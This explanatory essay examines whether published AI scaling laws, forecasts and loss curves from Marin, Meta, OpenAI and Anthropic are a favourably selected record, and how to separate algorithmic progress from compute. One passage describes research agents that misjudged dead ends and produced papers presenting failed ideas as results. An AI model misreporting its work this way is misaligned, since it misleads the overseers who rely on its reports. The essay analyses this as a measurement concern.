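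The team published a forecast for the 535-billion-parameter model based on runs 300 times smaller. The model trained on 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Hall wrote in early September that the run was "lining up with our predictions". Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026.

The forecast is a less strict test than it appears. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes it as a lower bound on performance, because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. Dial's chart of the run marks two changes to the training data mixture and two increases in the length of text the model reads at once. If a model changed this way beats its forecast, either the scaling law was too pessimistic or the changes helped. A miss would be more informative, since the changes were supposed to improve the result.

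Registration still removes one kind of selection, because Marin cannot publish a forecast and then pretend the run never happened. If it didn't report the result, outsiders would assume the worst, much as Grossman's buyers do about an unlabelled box of apples. OpenAI revealed its GPT-4 forecasts only after the run, so it could have withheld them without outsiders knowing.

Commercial developers' hidden runs may be less predictable than Marin's. Dial explains that Marin wanted to show it could train large models predictably, so it favoured designs close to ones that had already trained smoothly. The team also worked to refine the forecast before launch. A company trying to build the best possible model may take bigger risks and have more failures. Marin's runs also share people and code, so three accurate forecasts from Marin are weaker evidence than three from unrelated laboratories.

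Marin's record is also limited in scale. The new model used about a fortieth of Anthropic's rough ceiling of 10^26 operations. Marin isn't at the frontier in quality either. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) placed Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best downloadable models of similar size. A plateau or a new kind of instability that occurs only in the largest commercial runs would not show up in Marin's record.

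### Bad news that developers chose to publish

Companies sometimes publish unfavourable results about their own expensive models. DeepMind concluded in the Chinchilla paper that its large models had been trained on too little text, in effect admitting that it had spent a large training budget badly on Gopher, its earlier flagship. The paper also helped competitors avoid the same mistake.

But DeepMind had a remedy when it made the admission. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, so criticising the old model also promoted the new one. Khatri and colleagues likewise reported plateaus alongside a better method. A company has much less to announce when nobody can explain or overcome a plateau. Published failures may therefore be a favourable selection too, making problems look more solvable than they usually are.

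Meta's logbook and Marin's list are better evidence on this point because they include problems with no interesting solution, such as machines breaking and better-formatted text making no difference. Records like these are useful mainly because the developers decided to keep and release them before knowing what they would contain.

As AI agents take over more experimental work, it may become harder to keep such records accurate. Before a company decides whether to publish an experiment, someone has to judge whether it worked, and an agent may judge badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents received the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. They still produced two papers, and the researchers who wrote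 the original papers rejected both.

The agents' recurring faults included misjudging what counts as publishable research and struggling to back out of dead ends. An agent that doesn't recognise a dead end may present a failed idea as a finished result, and the company's internal record would then overstate its successes before any manager had chosen what to release. Two projects are too few to estimate how often this happens. The evaluators released the agents' logs with the expert reviews, so other researchers can compare what the agents did with how specialists judged it.

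## Whether later models confirm the published curves

The strongest argument against the suspicion that the public record is too favourable is that models have kept improving and several developers report similar scaling curves. Companies use these curves to plan their largest runs, so if the published ones were a lucky selection, the bigger models should have been disappointing. Outsiders can see the released models, even though they cannot see most training runs.

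### Forecasts that came true

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports Meta's forecast of how its largest model would score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Using models trained with up to 10^22 operations, Meta fitted a line relating training compute to the probability that a model assigned to the correct answers. It then added results from its older Llama 2 models and fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the share of questions answered correctly. The largest model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 3,800 times the maximum used to fit the line, and scored slightly better than forecast.

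A company that had picked its small runs to make the trend look better would more likely have forecast too high a score. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss and Marin's registered forecasts were also close to the actual results. Given these cases, selection alone is unlikely to explain why loss falls as compute increases.

But Meta, like OpenAI, published its forecast together with the outcome, and showed it for only one test. Many downstream tests follow no smooth trend, so readers cannot tell whether the method failed on others. Marin's forecasts do not have this weakness, but its largest run used only about a fifteenth of the compute of Meta's flagship.

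### Good models built on a faulty law

A company can build an excellent model using a badly wrong scaling law. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were among the best models of their day, although both were trained on too little text for their size. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted to DeepMind's data gives a loss of about 2.00 for a model with those parameter and token counts. By the same formula, a smaller model trained on more text could have reached that loss with about half the compute.

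A developer that looked only at its products would have seen steady progress and had little reason to suspect that it was wasting compute. The success of later models is therefore good evidence that a scaling law had some use, but only weak evidence that its exponents were right.

### Runs that never became products

Companies also select which of their trained models to release. Suppose a company releases five successful generations in a row, and that each large run independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the scaling trend holds and 50 per cent of the time if it has broken. With one run per generation, the chance of five successes is 0.59 if the trend holds and 0.03 if it has broken, so the streak is about 19 times as likely in the first case. If the company can make three attempts per generation and release one that succeeds, the chances are 0.995 and 0.51, so the streak is only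 about twice as likely if the trend holds.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth shows that a company can abandon or shelve a very large training run. Meta announced the model in April 2025, while still training it. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, with 288 billion active for each token, and Meta said that it beat leading competitors on several science and mathematics tests. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results, and had stopped running new tests on it after setting up a new AI laboratory. Meta did not release the model in 2025.

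Meta published no scaling forecast for Behemoth, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of failure this was. The loss may have matched the trend from smaller runs while the test scores disappointed, or a fault in the design or data may have spoiled the run. Behemoth is therefore weak evidence against the scaling trend. It is more useful as an example of a failure that became public largely because Meta had announced the model early.

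Charts of progress across the industry tend to hide such cases because they usually plot only the best model from any company at each date, so a developer that stalls drops off the chart. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commenter's forum thread that began in 2024, separates the trends for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The data are sparse, but they suggest that the smooth industry trend followed OpenAI for a while and then Anthropic.

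Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It repeated its analysis with the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead of only the models that set records. Its main finding, that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, did not change. This reduces the selection among released models, but both versions leave out unreleased models.

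### When developers agree

OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss histories within two weeks of each other in late 2026. The Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) lists Anthropic's values. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. OpenAI's loss also fell slowly for several years and faster in 2026. Faisal points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that each company uses its own text and units. Readers can therefore compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

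The resemblance between OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experiments would be. Anthropic published its curve in reply to OpenAI's, and both companies were arguing about how to control the pace of AI development. A developer whose loss had stalled would have had less reason to publish. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase had called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to release their figures, but only the curves that companies choose to release can be compared.

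Agreement between developers is also weaker evidence if they select their results in the same way. In the earlier example, if two developers each make one run and always report it, two clean results raise an outsider's belief in the trend from 0.5 to 0.84. If each makes five runs and reports a clean one whenever it gets one, two clean reports raise that belief only to 0.54. Ten such developers would all have to report clean runs to raise it to 0.69, the same level a single developer could reach with one clean run that it had promised to report whatever the result.

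Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer split the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, an equally good model would have about 5 per cent more loss per token. The chart would then understate OpenAI's progress around 2024, but the tokenizer change alone could not explain the steep fall in 2026.

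Future curves might also agree with each other because several developers had all understated their progress. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that if regulators or companies set limits on pretraining loss, a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. For example, it could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training without harming the finished product.

### Better models without lower loss

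Most people judge AI progress by what finished models can do, which can improve while pretraining loss barely changes, as with GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic compared loss with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
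| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The three Claude models gained 10.5 points with almost no change in loss, while GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Judging pretraining by these scores would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion in both cases, that Anthropic's had improved and that GPT-4.5's was a step backwards. GPT-4.5's lower loss is what a scaling law predicts for a larger model, but OpenAI has not published the compute figures needed to check whether the loss fell by as much as predicted.

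Epoch AI found that reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, improved about two to three times as fast as other models. It could not fully separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra computing these models use to answer questions. The three measures that showed faster progress were mostly tests of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. A fourth measure, which gives models five attempts at unusual programming tasks without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

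In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any fall in pretraining loss. At the same pretraining loss, open-weight reasoning models improved 52 per cent as fast as the leading open-weight models did overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. The estimate barely depended on whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other pretraining data. If the figure also holds for the largest commercial models, which Ivanov thinks is uncertain, about half of their recent improvement is not evidence for or against pretraining curves.

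### Separating algorithms from compute

A lower loss does not confirm the exponent either, because developers change their methods from one model to the next. Suppose a new method reaches any given loss with G times less compute than the old one. The scaling formula becomes

L = E + A·(G·C)^(−a)

Suppose a company's new model uses ten times the compute of its last one, and its loss is 20 per cent closer to the floor, E. Outsiders cannot work out the exponent a from these figures unless they know G.

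| Gain from better methods, G | Exponent, a | Reduction in the gap from another tenfold increase in compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 0.097 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.055 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.048 | 11% |

All three rows fit the new model equally well. If outsiders attribute the whole improvement to compute, they may expect almost twice as much improvement from the next increase in compute as it will produce.

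Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, much of the fall in Anthropic's loss may reflect a larger G, and the company's curve is poor evidence about the return on compute. Anthropic gave no compute figure for any particular model, so outsiders still cannot plot its losses against compute.

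Kaplan added that outside estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. This affects the exponent only if the error changed over time, because overestimating every model's compute by the same factor leaves the exponent unchanged. For example, if outsiders thought compute had risen fortyfold when it had risen tenfold, they would calculate an exponent of 0.060 instead of 0.097 in the first row of the table and underestimate the value of compute. In the forum thread started by backslashN, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov responded to Anthropic's disclosure by halving an earlier guess at the computing power behind some Claude Opus models. Nesov also noted that saying "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more than 10^26 operations.

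Estimates of G differ greatly. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of public methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, whereas sixfold annual gains would compound to about 47,000-fold over the same period.

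These estimates do not necessarily contradict each other. Patel and Han measured progress with ten relatively easy tests because they could not fairly compare losses across different training datasets. They suspected that better data might matter less for large models. They also argued that new model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by preventing problems such as unstable training. An experiment with small models would miss most of that benefit.

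There may be no single correct way to divide progress between algorithms and compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. A developer that adopts the method while moving from the smaller budget to the larger one ends up as if it had increased compute 400,000-fold with the old method. Researchers would credit the method with a factor of 1.1 or 4, depending on which scale they measured it at. Davidson asked AI companies to publish data that would help settle how much progress comes from each source.

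OpenAI's figures have the same problem. gw cited a statement by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that a model known as Spud combined two years of research. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then scaled up several times in quick succession. G and C would both have jumped within a few months, and a chart of loss by date cannot separate their contributions.

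### The return on ten times more compute

Released models are strong evidence that developers can build more capable systems. Together with the published losses, they also support the claim that loss keeps falling when developers add compute and improve their methods. They do not test the scaling exponent at the largest scales or isolate the effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

To measure that return directly, a developer would have to train one design on the same data mixture at two very large budgets and publish the loss and compute for each run. Commercial developers have little reason to do this, because once they have a better method, a full-size run with the old one would be expensive and produce a worse model.

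The largest scales may also remain unexplored for some time. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, although it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Forecasts of capability would then depend less on the far end of the scaling curve, but anyone deciding whether to pay for a run of 10^27 operations would need to know whether the curve holds at that scale.

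Anthropic may soon attempt a run of that size. 机器之心 reports that the company has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov guessed that the model would use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Before the run begins, Anthropic could still register the planned compute and a forecast of the model's loss.
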